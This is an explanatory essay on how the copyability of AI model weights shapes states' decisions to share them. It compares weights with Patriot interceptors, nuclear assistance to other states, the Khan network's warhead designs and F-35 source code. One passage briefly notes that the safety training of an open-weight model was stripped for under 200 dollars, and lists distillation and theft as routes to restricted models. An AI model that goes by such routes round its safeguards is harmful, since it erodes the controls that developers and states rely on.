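# How the copyability of AI model weights changes states' decisions to share them

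## What does it mean to share an AI model, and why is a copy different from a missile?

A state that delivers a missile battery to an ally must do without those launchers, radar and interceptors until factories build replacements, but a state that sends an ally the file containing a trained AI model can still use the model exactly as before. The sender is no longer the only holder, however, and it cannot reverse that by asking for the file back, because the ally may have made copies.

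Governments have begun to regulate the strongest AI models much as they regulate strategic goods. In June 2026 the United States restricted who could use two American models through export controls, the rules it had used to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first time anyone had enforced such controls on access to an AI model. Companies own nearly all of these models, in China as in the United States, so a state mostly shares or withholds a model by allowing, ordering or forbidding its owner to share it.

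### The file and the cost of copying it

An AI model of this kind is a network of simple processing nodes joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, training algorithms run huge numbers of examples through the network and adjust the connections when the model makes mistakes. The result is a very long list of numbers, the model weights. Assembling the data, specialist staff and computing power to build a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

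Running the model means loading its weights, which are numbers, onto chips and combining them with a user's input to compute an answer. The weights do not wear out with use. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Computing power is a serious requirement, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) counts the infrastructure for serving a model among the things a user needs, besides the weights, to have real access.

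Copying the numbers is cheap, and Kimi K3 shows how cheap. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of this model in July 2026, and there are 2.8 trillion of them. If each took up one byte, or eight bits, the file would be 2.8 terabytes. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, the transfer time would be

2.8 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 22,400 seconds,

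or a little over six hours. The real file is smaller, because Moonshot trained the model to work with weights of about four bits, a coarser rounding of each number. At exactly four bits apiece the weights would come to 1.4 terabytes. Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish model files, lists the whole package at 1.56 terabytes. The surplus is presumably scaling factors that the number format stores alongside the weights, plus some parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision. The transfer then takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second and 21 minutes at ten. The file also fits on a two-terabyte portable drive.

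A holder can shrink the model further without asking anyone. One user's version, posted on Hugging Face as *Kimi K3 GGUF*, rounds the weights to an average of about 2.7 bits, which cuts the file to about 60 percent of its original size, probably with some loss of quality. The example is still current, since the successor that Moonshot published in November has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

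Missiles, like AI models, are expensive to develop. Each additional missile also requires propellant, guidance parts and factory time, while another copy of a model's weights takes an afternoon to make.

### Rival and excludable goods

Economists have a vocabulary for this difference. The standard source is Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, a paper about economic growth that borrowed two ideas from the study of public finance. A good is rival if one party's use of it stops another party from using it, and non-rival if any number of parties can use it without leaving less for the rest. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. The two properties are independent, which gives a grid with four cells. (A centrifuge, in what follows, is the spinning machine that enriches uranium for reactors or bombs.)

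| | Holder can keep others out | Holder cannot keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | a missile; a centrifuge | a space in a shopping-centre car park |
| **Non-rival** | a secret weights file | a published scientific paper |

Romer gives the example of a car park, where only one car fits in a space but guarding the space would cost more than it is worth.

Romer explains why non-rivalry matters by writing output as F(A, X), where A stands for designs and X for everything rival, such as machines and workers. Then F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). A maker of disk drives with one factory and 100 workers can double its output by adding a second factory and another 100 workers, without a second design. Similarly, a missile is rival but the drawings for it are not. A state that hands over drawings keeps its own set, though the recipient still has to build a factory to make the missiles.

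A file of model weights is both the design and most of the finished product. The main thing a recipient still needs that can't be copied is the chips to run it on. Comparing the file with a missile, or even a centrifuge, can therefore mislead. Centrifuge drawings are a closer comparison because they can also be copied, but they can't enrich uranium until someone builds the centrifuges.

Excludability is the property that can change. Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, observed that for a rival good "possession ensures excludability". Whoever has a missile keeps everyone else from having it. To exclude others, the holder of a non-rival good must do something extra, such as encrypt it or rely on a law against copying. Romer's examples were thefts and alleged thefts of trade secrets from Du Pont, Intel and General Electric, in which the victims could go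 on using the secrets. General Electric still had its turbine drawings, but it stood to lose its position as the only firm that had them.

A government whose secret weights leaked would be in General Electric's position, and so would one that deliberately gave a copy away. Theft and gift have the same effect on the supplier's own capability. They differ in who ends up with the copy and in what the supplier got in return.

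Romer (2015), in *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years*, distinguishes rivalry, which concerns what production makes possible, from excludability, which depends on a choice of rules. Within a country, a legislature can write such rules and courts can enforce them. Lawmaking and enforcement are much weaker between states, so states must rely mostly on secrecy for the protection that copyright provides at home.

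A weights file is excludable only while it stays secret. Once published, it is permanently available to others, like a scientific paper. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 illustrates the limits of rules after publication. Under a clause that Willison (2026) highlights in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, businesses that sell access to hosted models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if their revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds 20 million dollars over twelve months. A cloud company with lawyers will probably comply, but a foreign intelligence service that downloads the same file has little reason to, and Moonshot would probably never find out.

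### Three ways to share a model

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of model release, from fully closed to fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) further set apart the downloadable models that anyone is free to download.

For a state deciding what to share, most of these distinctions matter less than what it will still have afterwards, so three forms of sharing are enough. Hosted access lets others use a model that stays on the supplier's servers. A controlled copy is a set of weights that the supplier gives to a named recipient under conditions. Open release publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model.

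| Form | Supplier's own use | Exclusivity (the advantage of others' lacking the capability) | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | kept, less the computing time spent on other users | mostly kept | kept |
| Controlled copy | kept | shared with the recipient and anyone the recipient passes it to | only as good as the recipient's promise |
| Open release | kept | gone | gone |

The column for own use would be different for missiles, because a supplier can no longer use a missile it has given away. Hosted access is the most tightly controlled of the three forms of sharing, but it is the only one that keeps using the supplier's resources, since each foreign request occupies chips that could have served a domestic one. Handing over the file takes less of the supplier's computing capacity than answering the recipient's requests for years.

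The June 2026 order showed that a state can cut off access to a hosted model without recovering anything, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. On 12 June, as Rozenshtein recounts, the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two newest models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, concluded that access to such models is a privilege the producing state can withdraw in days and without regard to alliances.

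Hosted access mostly preserves exclusivity, but not fully, because a model's outputs leave the servers even though its weights do not. A rival can collect those outputs and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists distillation, outright theft, and access bought through intermediaries among the ways a determined adversary can obtain a substitute for a restricted model.

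A controlled copy is the hardest of the three forms to judge. The supplier can demand that the recipient delete the file, and it can stop sending newer versions, but it cannot easily check that the file was deleted. Restrictions built into the model are also weak. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model, for under 200 dollars of computing. Commey analyses a similar policy to the controlled copy, in which selected defenders get a model before everyone else, and finds that it can be the best choice under some assumptions. The analysis leaves out leaks from the selected recipients, which are likely to be the main worry for a state assessing an ally's security services.

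Open release gives up the most control over a model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any later date but can never close an open one. After release, the developer cannot restrict access, monitor use or roll back a faulty version. The admission carries some weight because one of the two partners behind the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has a commercial reason to play the problem down.

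Moonshot shared Kimi K3 in two of these forms within eleven days. It announced the model on its Kimi website on 16 July 2026, offered it at first only through its own apps and servers, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Until then, the company could have changed its mind with some embarrassment. It published the weights on the 27th, and the same day Willison found seven providers already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models.

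Model weights are much harder to recall than missiles. A supplier can seldom switch off a missile battery it has delivered, but each missile can be fired only once, the unfired ones need spare parts, and the recipient of ten cannot turn them into a thousand. A weights file can be used and copied any number of times, and it needs no spare parts.

### Two opposed predictions

Non-rivalry is a reason to expect states to share AI models generously. Romer pointed out in his essay on growth that if two countries each have engineers working on the same problem, one team could supply both countries and the other could stop work without reducing world output. By the same reasoning, sharing AI models should be common, because the giver keeps its full capability and may gain friends and customers. This free-copy prediction implies that states will share models earlier, with more recipients and on looser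 terms than they ever did with missiles or centrifuges.

The no-recall prediction is that copyability will instead make states guard weights more closely than hardware. A recipient can copy the weights as easily as the supplier did, so one gift may arm countries that the supplier never chose, and the supplier cannot undo this later. A government that is unsure has good reason to wait, since it can always open a closed model next year. On this view, states will share weights mainly once rivals have something comparable and sharing gives up little exclusivity.

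By 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, had weighed both lines of thought in a report on openly available weights, which includes *Geopolitical Considerations*. The agency said that open weights could bring closer cooperation with allies and spread American models in place of competitors'. It also said that hostile states could use the same weights in military and intelligence work where the developers could not see it, and could escape some of the pressure of chip controls because they would no longer have to train such models themselves. The agency described the size of the added military risk as unknown. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them.

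Hosted access makes the two predictions hard to test, because a government could let forty friendly countries use its best model over the internet without giving any of them the file, and both camps could cite that as support. The predictions therefore have to be about copies. The case that best separates them is a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, and an ally that the supplier trusts with its best aircraft. That ally gets the weights if free copying matters most, but only an account on the supplier's servers if the impossibility of recall matters more.

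## What made states give or withhold missiles and centrifuges?

Both predictions compare AI models with older strategic goods, so they depend on how freely states shared those goods and what stopped them from sharing more. Missiles and nuclear technology need separate treatment. A government that teaches another to make a bomb keeps all its own bombs, so its reasons for refusing must differ from those of a government short of missiles.

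### What a transferred missile costs

The American Patriot air-defence system is the best current example, because its interceptors are scarce and Ukraine relies on them to stop Russian ballistic missiles. *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that Ukraine has received about 600 interceptors since the 2022 invasion. The newest type costs about 3.9 million dollars (Small Wars Journal, 2026), so replacing all 600 at that price would cost roughly 2.3 billion dollars.

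Replacing interceptors also takes time. Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* puts output at about 650 a year, half of them for American forces. At that rate, those forces would need nearly two years of deliveries to replace 600. For a new order, CSIS's *Last Rounds?* estimates about 52 months from the funding request to the last delivery.

These sums overstate what the gifts took from American stocks. Some of the 600 came off the production line under contracts for Ukraine, and European governments supplied others. The war with Iran that began in February 2026 drained far more, reducing the American stock from an estimated 2,330 interceptors to between 759 and 827 by late July, as Korte (2026) reported in the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*. The Pentagon's list of equipment sent to Ukraine covers 102 kinds, worth 85 billion dollars in all, and CSIS found that only four had played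 a part in the air war against Iran. It concluded that aid to partners is a problem only for a few scarce munitions, such as the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. Most of the American Stinger inventory went to Ukraine.

This weakens the free-copy prediction a little. If governments seldom refused to share because they would lose stock, removing that loss should change their decisions less than the Patriot example suggests.

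When stocks are short, though, governments do hold back because they lose the missiles they give away. President Zelenskyy said in October 2026 that Ukraine was getting 12 Patriots a month, about a quarter of the earlier rate, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine faces another year of critical Patriot interceptor shortages* (2026). A month later, 60 missiles that allies had already paid for were still waiting for approval by Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, according to Ukrainian sources cited in Zoria's *Allies paid for 60 Patriot missiles to stop Russia's ballistic missiles* (2026). Kyiv feared that Washington was using the shipments as leverage for a quick settlement with Russia, but a shortage would explain the delay just as well. Japan has also reportedly heard that its 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles may arrive late.

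Recipients are also reluctant to pass missiles on because they would have fewer left. Zelenskyy complained that a European government willing to give Ukraine its Patriots first needs written American consent and an American promise to replace them. Washington has to enforce the consent rule, but a government would want replacements anyway, because it can't fire interceptors it has handed over. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe are 'beyond critical'* (2026), Ed Arnold of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said that some countries, including Germany, had bought Patriot systems and had nothing to fire from them. A NATO spokesman denied that the shortage was so severe. Still, a country that is close to running out is unlikely to give interceptors away, whatever it has or hasn't promised the United States.

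Manufacturing licences are a better guide to how states treat the copyable part of a weapon. Letting another country build Patriot interceptors doesn't reduce American stocks, and would eventually shorten the queue for them. Yet by August 2026 Washington had licensed only Germany and Japan to make them (Myre and Bowman 2026, *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine*). President Trump publicly promised Ukraine a licence but had not granted one by November, and *America's missile shield is running low just as Ukraine asks for more* (bne IntelliNews 2026) reported that Boeing was refusing one too. Secrecy is probably only part of the reason, since the manufacturers have a business to protect and a Ukrainian factory would be within range of Russian missiles. An agreement in October to co-produce Patriot interceptors in Poland suggests that the shortage is leading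 Washington to relax its policy, at least within NATO.

### When states helped others towards a bomb

Nuclear assistance shows what governments do when a transfer barely reduces the supplier's own arsenal. The standard work on it is Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb*, published as an article in 2009 and a book in 2010, which examines why any state would help another acquire nuclear weapons.

Kroenig studies what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance, which takes three forms: help in designing and building a nuclear weapon, the transfer of significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, and help in building plants that could produce either, by enriching uranium or by separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. The definition excludes research and power reactors, scientific exchanges, uranium mining, and the missiles and bombers that might carry a bomb.

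Kroenig's data cover 1951 to 2000. He counted nuclear-armed states and those that had mastered parts of the fuel cycle as possible suppliers, and all states without nuclear weapons as possible recipients. A companion article, *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), requires at least two sources for each transfer and lists twelve recipients. The last column below adds the year Kroenig gives for each recipient's first weapon.

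| Recipient | Supplier | First help | Kind of help | First weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Soviet Union | 1958 | reprocessing, enrichment | 1964 |
| Israel | France | 1959 | reprocessing, weapon design | 1967 |
| Japan | France | 1971 | reprocessing | none |
| Pakistan | France, China | 1974 | reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | 1990 |
| Taiwan | France | 1975 | reprocessing | none |
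| Iraq | Italy | 1976 | reprocessing | none |
| Brazil | Germany | 1979 | reprocessing, enrichment | none |
| Egypt | France | 1980 | reprocessing | none |
| Iran | China, Pakistan | 1984–1995 | reprocessing, enrichment | none |
| Algeria | China | 1986 | reprocessing | none |
| Libya | Pakistan | 1997 | reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | none |
| North Korea | Pakistan | 1997 | reprocessing, enrichment | 2006 |

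The United States, the strongest military power throughout the period, supplied none of them. The Soviet Union helped one country and then stopped, while France helped five.

*Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2010) explains this pattern by which states are harmed when another state gets the bomb. Kroenig calls a state powerful relative to another if it could invade it, and in a talk about the book he listed what such a state stands to lose. Invading becomes too dangerous, and threats to invade are no longer believable. A crisis in the region may draw the powerful state in. It has to spend diplomatic, military and intelligence effort on the new nuclear state, and its offers of protection are worth less to countries that can protect themselves. A state too weak to invade loses none of this, and may even gain if the new bomb constrains a stronger rival.

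A state is therefore more likely to give sensitive assistance if it cannot project military power over the recipient, if the two share an enemy whom a new bomb would constrain, and if the supplier doesn't depend on a superpower. Superpowers have forces everywhere, so they oppose new nuclear states everywhere and press would-be suppliers not to help. That pressure works best on governments that rely on the superpower for their own defence.

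In the statistical test, the potential supplier's strategic position mattered most, and there was no support for economic explanations. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to help, according to *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), Good Authority's summary of the article.

*Importing the Bomb* measures what the help did for those who received it, which bears on the supplier's decision because it indicates how much exclusivity a supplier gave up. Kroenig used a Cox proportional-hazard model, which estimates how far a given factor multiplies the chance that a state gets its first weapon in a particular year. The data contain 156 countries and 5,901 country-years. With wealth, industrial capacity, military rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade held constant, the coefficient on sensitive assistance is 2.093, and

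e^2.093 ≈ 8.1,

so a state that had received help was about eight times as likely to acquire a weapon in any given year as a similar state that had not. Kroenig reports this as an increase of 711 percent. Among the 18 states that had weapons programmes anyway, the multiplier falls to about 4.4. When he compared aided states only with the unaided ones that most resembled them, it rose above 13.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. The standard error on the main estimate implies a 95 percent range from about 2.3 to 28 times. The result held when Kroenig dropped each of the three countries in turn, but each rerun still depended on the other two.

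### France and Israel

The French case fits Kroenig's theory best. In 1958 Israel had little more than an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. From 1959 to 1965 France built a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave Israel a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists in France and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967.

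Israel had also asked the United States for help, and Washington had refused. The Kennedy administration even tried to stop the French from helping. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, an account of a talk by Kroenig, mentions a 1963 American intelligence estimate that warned a regional clash could escalate into one between the superpowers. Washington had forces and clients in the Middle East and would have had to deal with such a war.

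France had no comparable position there and could not project power over Israel. The two countries also shared an enemy in Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt, which was supporting the Algerian rebels while France fought to keep Algeria. An Israeli bomb would give Nasser a threat much closer to home to worry about, and the superpowers would have to deal with any problems it caused them.

The evidence fits less well with the claim that France could ignore the superpowers. France tested its first bomb only in 1960, after the help had begun, and it was a NATO member under American protection. It did resist American pressure, but inferring a state's independence from its resistance would be circular. Deciding in advance which allies are vulnerable to pressure takes judgement. West Germany, with American troops on its soil, also helped another state, although this theory predicts that it would not.

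### Money and other objections

Kroenig's main argument against the usual alternative explanation, that states sell nuclear technology because they need the money, is that suppliers often charged little or nothing. The Soviet Union, for instance, "loaned" China key components for its enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1958 and 1960, partly because it feared an American attack on China and wanted its ally to be better able to deter one.

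The table supports the money explanation more than this answer allows. It is hard to name an enemy that West Germany shared with Brazil, and the French deals with Japan and Taiwan also look more like industrial exports than moves against a common adversary. The table also lists France as a supplier to Egypt in 1980, two decades after France helped Israel in order to contain Egypt. IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a summary from the research-training programme that supported Kroenig's doctorate, contains a more modest version of his claim, which is that states sometimes help for profit, but not when it would undermine their own security. That version fits Brazil and Japan well enough, since neither threatened the seller.

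In a review of *Exporting the Bomb*, Michael argued that two later cases, North Korea's help to Syria and Russia's to Iran, seemed to be mainly about money. He said the same of the network run by A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who stole centrifuge know-how in Europe and whose contacts later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kroenig replies that Khan had the support of Pakistan's government, which was estranged from Washington at the time and wanted to make trouble for the United States by arming its adversaries.

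In a review of Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb*, Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubted that anyone can settle this question. Wellerstein thought the archives supported the theory for France, but found the Pakistani case unclear and questioned whether it made sense to attribute a single strategic logic to such a fractured state. Kroenig's model treats each state as one decision-maker, so it cannot account for a sum that is too small to matter to a treasury but may matter a great deal to the officials and engineers who receive it. Wellerstein was also unconvinced by the defence that the theory is only "probabilistic", since it isn't clear what a probability means for a choice that a few people make once.

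The same review mentions that Kroenig's definition excludes an awkward case. The United States let British scientists take part in the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, and essentially accepted that Britain would get a bomb as a result. The episode also predates his data on suppliers. If it counted, it would fit the condition about shared enemies but go against the first condition, because the strongest state in the world would have helped an ally.

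The coding is also coarse. It records only whether a country received sensitive assistance, so Italy's help to Iraq counts as much as the entire complex that France built at Dimona, although Kroenig himself says that Iraq and Taiwan received little. Egypt is coded inconsistently. The table lists it as a recipient of French reprocessing help, but the discussion of cases describes it as a country that looked for a supplier for decades and was turned away. These problems probably make the effect of serious help look smaller, because Iraq, Taiwan and Egypt are all counted as aided and none of them got a bomb.

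Matthew Fuhrmann, another political scientist, challenged Kroenig's distinction between sensitive technology and civilian cooperation. His *Spreading Temptation* examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. Kroenig had found no evidence that civilian cooperation spreads weapons. If Fuhrmann is right, suppliers gave more help towards weapons than they realised, much of it through cooperation on electricity and medicine.

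The two accounts are closer on motives. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that states give civilian nuclear help to strengthen their allies, to court the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. Strategy matters in both accounts, but allies receive more help in Fuhrmann's. A powerful state will build an ally a power station to strengthen the alliance but refuse it an enrichment plant, partly because an ally with its own bomb needs the alliance less.

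Smugglers and private firms may let a determined buyer do without a government's help. But Kroenig argued at a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event that states remain the more worrying suppliers. According to the event's summary, this is because states have resources and expertise that smugglers lack, and can undermine export controls from the inside.

### Why centrifuge help was slow and partial

Four of the twelve recipients in the table got a bomb, six, eight, nine and sixteen years after they first received help. The other eight have none, although several had stopped trying or never wanted one.

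Part of the delay comes from the machines. A gas centrifuge is a metal cylinder that spins uranium gas so that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Kroenig gives the speed as 300 metres per second, close to the speed of sound, so the cylinder needs strong alloys and precise balancing. One centrifuge separates very little, so a plant needs long chains of them. Khan's network collected parts from firms and workshops in Western Europe, Malaysia, South Africa and elsewhere.

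The rest of the delay comes from tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that engineers learn by doing and can't fully write down. Inexperienced teams lose centrifuges when the cylinders spin out of control and crash. Between 1981 and 1991 Iraq tried centrifuges and several other ways to enrich uranium, failed repeatedly, and settled on electromagnetic separation. The programme cost many billions of dollars and produced no bomb.

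Suppliers could provide expertise along with the machines. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Michael adds that Khan passed knowledge of advanced centrifuges to China in return. A weapon design is far easier to transfer than this kind of expertise because it is a document.

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist, argued in 2005 that states without deep nuclear experience would keep struggling even after they received help. Kroenig objects that Montgomery did not test this systematically, and holds that supplier states can provide the missing experience by building and even running plants for the recipient. Libya's case supports Montgomery's argument. From 1997 Pakistan gave it enrichment and reprocessing help and a weapon design, but a few years later Libya agreed to give up its programme without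 having built a weapon. Kroenig's view fits Israel better. The outcomes probably differed because France built Israel a working complex and trained the people who would run it, whereas Khan's network shipped components to Libya. Libya also had much less time than Pakistan had needed.

Tacit knowledge also burdens the supplier, because its own specialists have to teach. *Keep your enemies safer*, a study of why states share or withhold technology that prevents accidental and unauthorised nuclear detonations, finds that sharing the more complex devices requires close cooperation. Scientists have to build enough trust to pass on their skill without giving away secrets. Enrichment presumably involves the same difficulty. A supplier with engineers on site can see how far the recipient has got, and can withdraw those engineers.

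The Soviet Union stopped helping China in 1960, but China still tested a bomb in 1964 because it had components and trained technicians that Moscow could not take back. By the late 1960s, Soviet leaders were considering an attack on the Chinese arsenal. The Soviet Union had given up none of its own warheads by helping, but it could no longer threaten China without facing a neighbour that could threaten it with nuclear weapons in return. Every item on Kroenig's list of what powerful states lose is a loss of this kind. Sharing model weights also means losing exclusivity, a problem that is therefore at least as old as the nuclear programmes of the 1950s.

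## How have states handled military secrets that could be copied?

Anyone who holds the drawings for a weapon can copy them and pass them on. China gave Pakistan a warhead design in the early 1980s, and about twenty years later it turned up in Libya, among papers partly in Chinese.

### The warhead design that reached Libya

In 1982, according to written accounts by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani military aircraft left the western Chinese city of Urumqi with five steel boxes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. It also carried the blueprint of a simple weapon that China had already tested. RealClearWorld's *China's Nuclear Proliferation* (2009), which reprints the opening of a Washington Post report on these accounts, notes that Chinese officials had denied any such help for a quarter of a century. Khan had reason to distort the story. When he wrote *A letter written by A.Q. Khan to his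 wife* in December 2003, he was preparing her for trouble with the Pakistani government, and it suited him to present his dealings as state policy. But American officials said that the accounts confirmed what their intelligence agencies had long concluded. The Chinese papers in Libya also support the accounts. The National Security Archive (2004), which publishes declassified documents, wrote that no earlier evidence had conclusively linked China to Pakistan's weapons programme.

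The uranium and the blueprint came on different terms. Khan described the uranium as a loan. Pakistan stored it until 1985, when it could enrich its own uranium and offered to return China's. According to an account quoted in *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* (2017), China replied that Pakistan could keep it, in gratitude for help with Chinese centrifuges. Offering to return the drawings would have meant little, because Pakistan's engineers had had about three years to copy them. Pakistan's side of the exchange was much bulkier. Khan's letter mentions 135 planeloads of machines and instruments for an enrichment plant south-west of Xian, and teams from each country that spent weeks at a time in the other.

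China's motives are not fully known. China and Pakistan had both fought wars with India, which tested a nuclear device in 1974, so the gift fits Kroenig's condition about a shared enemy. Giving away the uranium was the more unusual step. In Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts*, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists says he knows of no other case in which a nuclear state gave such material to a non-nuclear state for military use.

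The Chinese bomb design was probably worth less to Pakistan than the uranium that came with it. In June 1981 State Department analysts already thought Pakistan "probably capable of producing a workable device", according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, but they did not expect its enrichment plant to yield enough uranium for a test before 1983. Determined beginners could also design a bomb without secret information. In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, participants at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California produced a credible design in three years from unclassified sources alone, according to the National Security Archive. Still, a design that China had tested saved Pakistan time and reduced its doubts. The uranium's value is a little less certain, because by Khan's account Pakistan left it in storage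 for about three years, even though it had a tested design and enough material for two bombs. Perhaps Pakistan saw little point in building two bombs that it could not replace, or perhaps it still lacked some of the manufacturing skill.

*Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that Khan's network later offered customers a nearly complete set of blueprints and manuals for the Chinese warhead to persuade them to buy its much more expensive centrifuges. The papers cost Khan almost nothing to copy, and a buyer could not use them until it had enriched uranium.

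Libya received the papers in late 2001 or early 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, later investigated what Libya had done with them. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports no sign of work on a weapon and concludes that Libya could not have designed or manufactured the components. Libya also had no uranium to put in a weapon. It had first discussed centrifuges with Khan in 1984 and decided they were beyond its means. Around 1991 it bought technical information and some parts, and felt it had overpaid. It got a single centrifuge to work in October 2000 and then ordered 10,000 of a newer type. Their parts began arriving in quantity in December 2002, but without the rotating pieces. When Libya gave up the programme a year later, it had never enriched any uranium.

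By then the Chinese government had changed its position on proliferation. It had joined the IAEA in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but it could not take back the design it had given away.

### The Tinner files

The same network held more advanced designs on computers. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized files from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, who had helped supply Libya's centrifuge programme. The encrypted files totalled more than 1,000 megabytes, far less than Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. They included designs for warheads smaller than the one in Libya, and Albright reports that Pakistani officials were shocked to realise that these must have come from their own arsenal. Pakistan's foreign ministry publicly denied that any foreigner had access to its designs. If Albright is right, Khan or someone close to him passed on secrets that his government never agreed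 to share.

Nobody knows how many copies of the design exist. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* cites reports that investigators also found it on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. It is uncertain whether Iran or North Korea received it. A senior IAEA official asked Albright how the authorities could recover the designs when they were not sure who had them.

Even the Swiss government had trouble destroying its own copies of the Tinner files. The cabinet decided in November 2007 to destroy them, officially to keep them from terrorists, and the IAEA oversaw the work. A diplomat who spoke to Crail's magazine suspected that the real purpose was to hide the Tinner family's work for the CIA. At the end of 2008, federal prosecutors found copies in their own archives, including 58 pages on the manufacture of nuclear weapons. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner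 files* reports that the justice ministry then had to destroy those too. If a government can lose track of copies within its own offices, a supplier probably can't confirm that another government has deleted a model.

Leaked weights would be more useful to a government than these designs were to Libya, because the government can openly buy or rent the chips it still needs, though perhaps not as many as it wants.

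### Selling the F-35 and keeping its code

A buyer can also give away a weapon's secrets by letting someone else study it. In 1968 American analysts reported that Pakistan had apparently given China access to its F-104 fighters, violating an agreement with the Pentagon, according to the National Security Archive. In the early 1980s Pakistan asked for F-16s with the same radar as the most advanced American model. CIA officials warned that Pakistan would probably share the technology with China, but Secretary of State George Shultz thought refusing would make Pakistan less cooperative over its nuclear programme.

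To copy an F-104, China would still have had to take one apart and work out how to build it. Software is easier to copy, and its source code, the version programmers read and write, also shows how it works. An aircraft's computers run machine code translated from the source code. A customer can fly the aircraft with only the machine code, but needs the source code to change the program easily.

The F-35 fighter depends on about eight million lines of code. Britain and seven other countries helped pay for its development, and in 2006 several of them objected to American restrictions on the technology. Lord Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, told Congress in March that Britain would not join the production phase unless it could operate and sustain the aircraft itself (FlightGlobal, *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*). He threatened to cancel a £12 billion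 order, arguing that if Britain did not control the software, the Americans could switch off the jets without warning (Webster (2006), *Britain Warns US Over Jet Software Codes*, citing Drayson's interview with a British newspaper).

The dispute ended in a compromise. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair jointly stated that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the F-35 and so keep "operational sovereignty" over it. Officials signed a statement of principles in July, with classified annexes on particular technologies to follow, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*. Britain joined the production phase on 12 December, and Drayson said he had the assurances he needed.

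In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the F-35 programme's international side at the Pentagon, said that no partner would get the source code, and added, "That includes everybody." The United States would instead set up its own facility to develop the software and distribute upgrades. Defense Industry Daily treated this as backtracking on the 2006 agreement. *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes* reported that the British defence ministry said it had the data it needed at that stage and expected to receive the rest. The American and British statements are compatible if Britain was never promised the code itself. But a country that depends on an American facility to change its software has rather limited sovereignty.

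The United States could have copied the F-35's code for Britain at almost no cost. It refused, even though Britain was a close ally that was helping to pay for the aircraft and had threatened to withdraw. This is good evidence that losing exclusivity can matter more to a state than the cost of making a copy. Turkey's case shows why the refusal was prudent. The United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles and kept the F-35s built for it, but it could not have taken back the aircraft's eight million lines of code if it had shared them.

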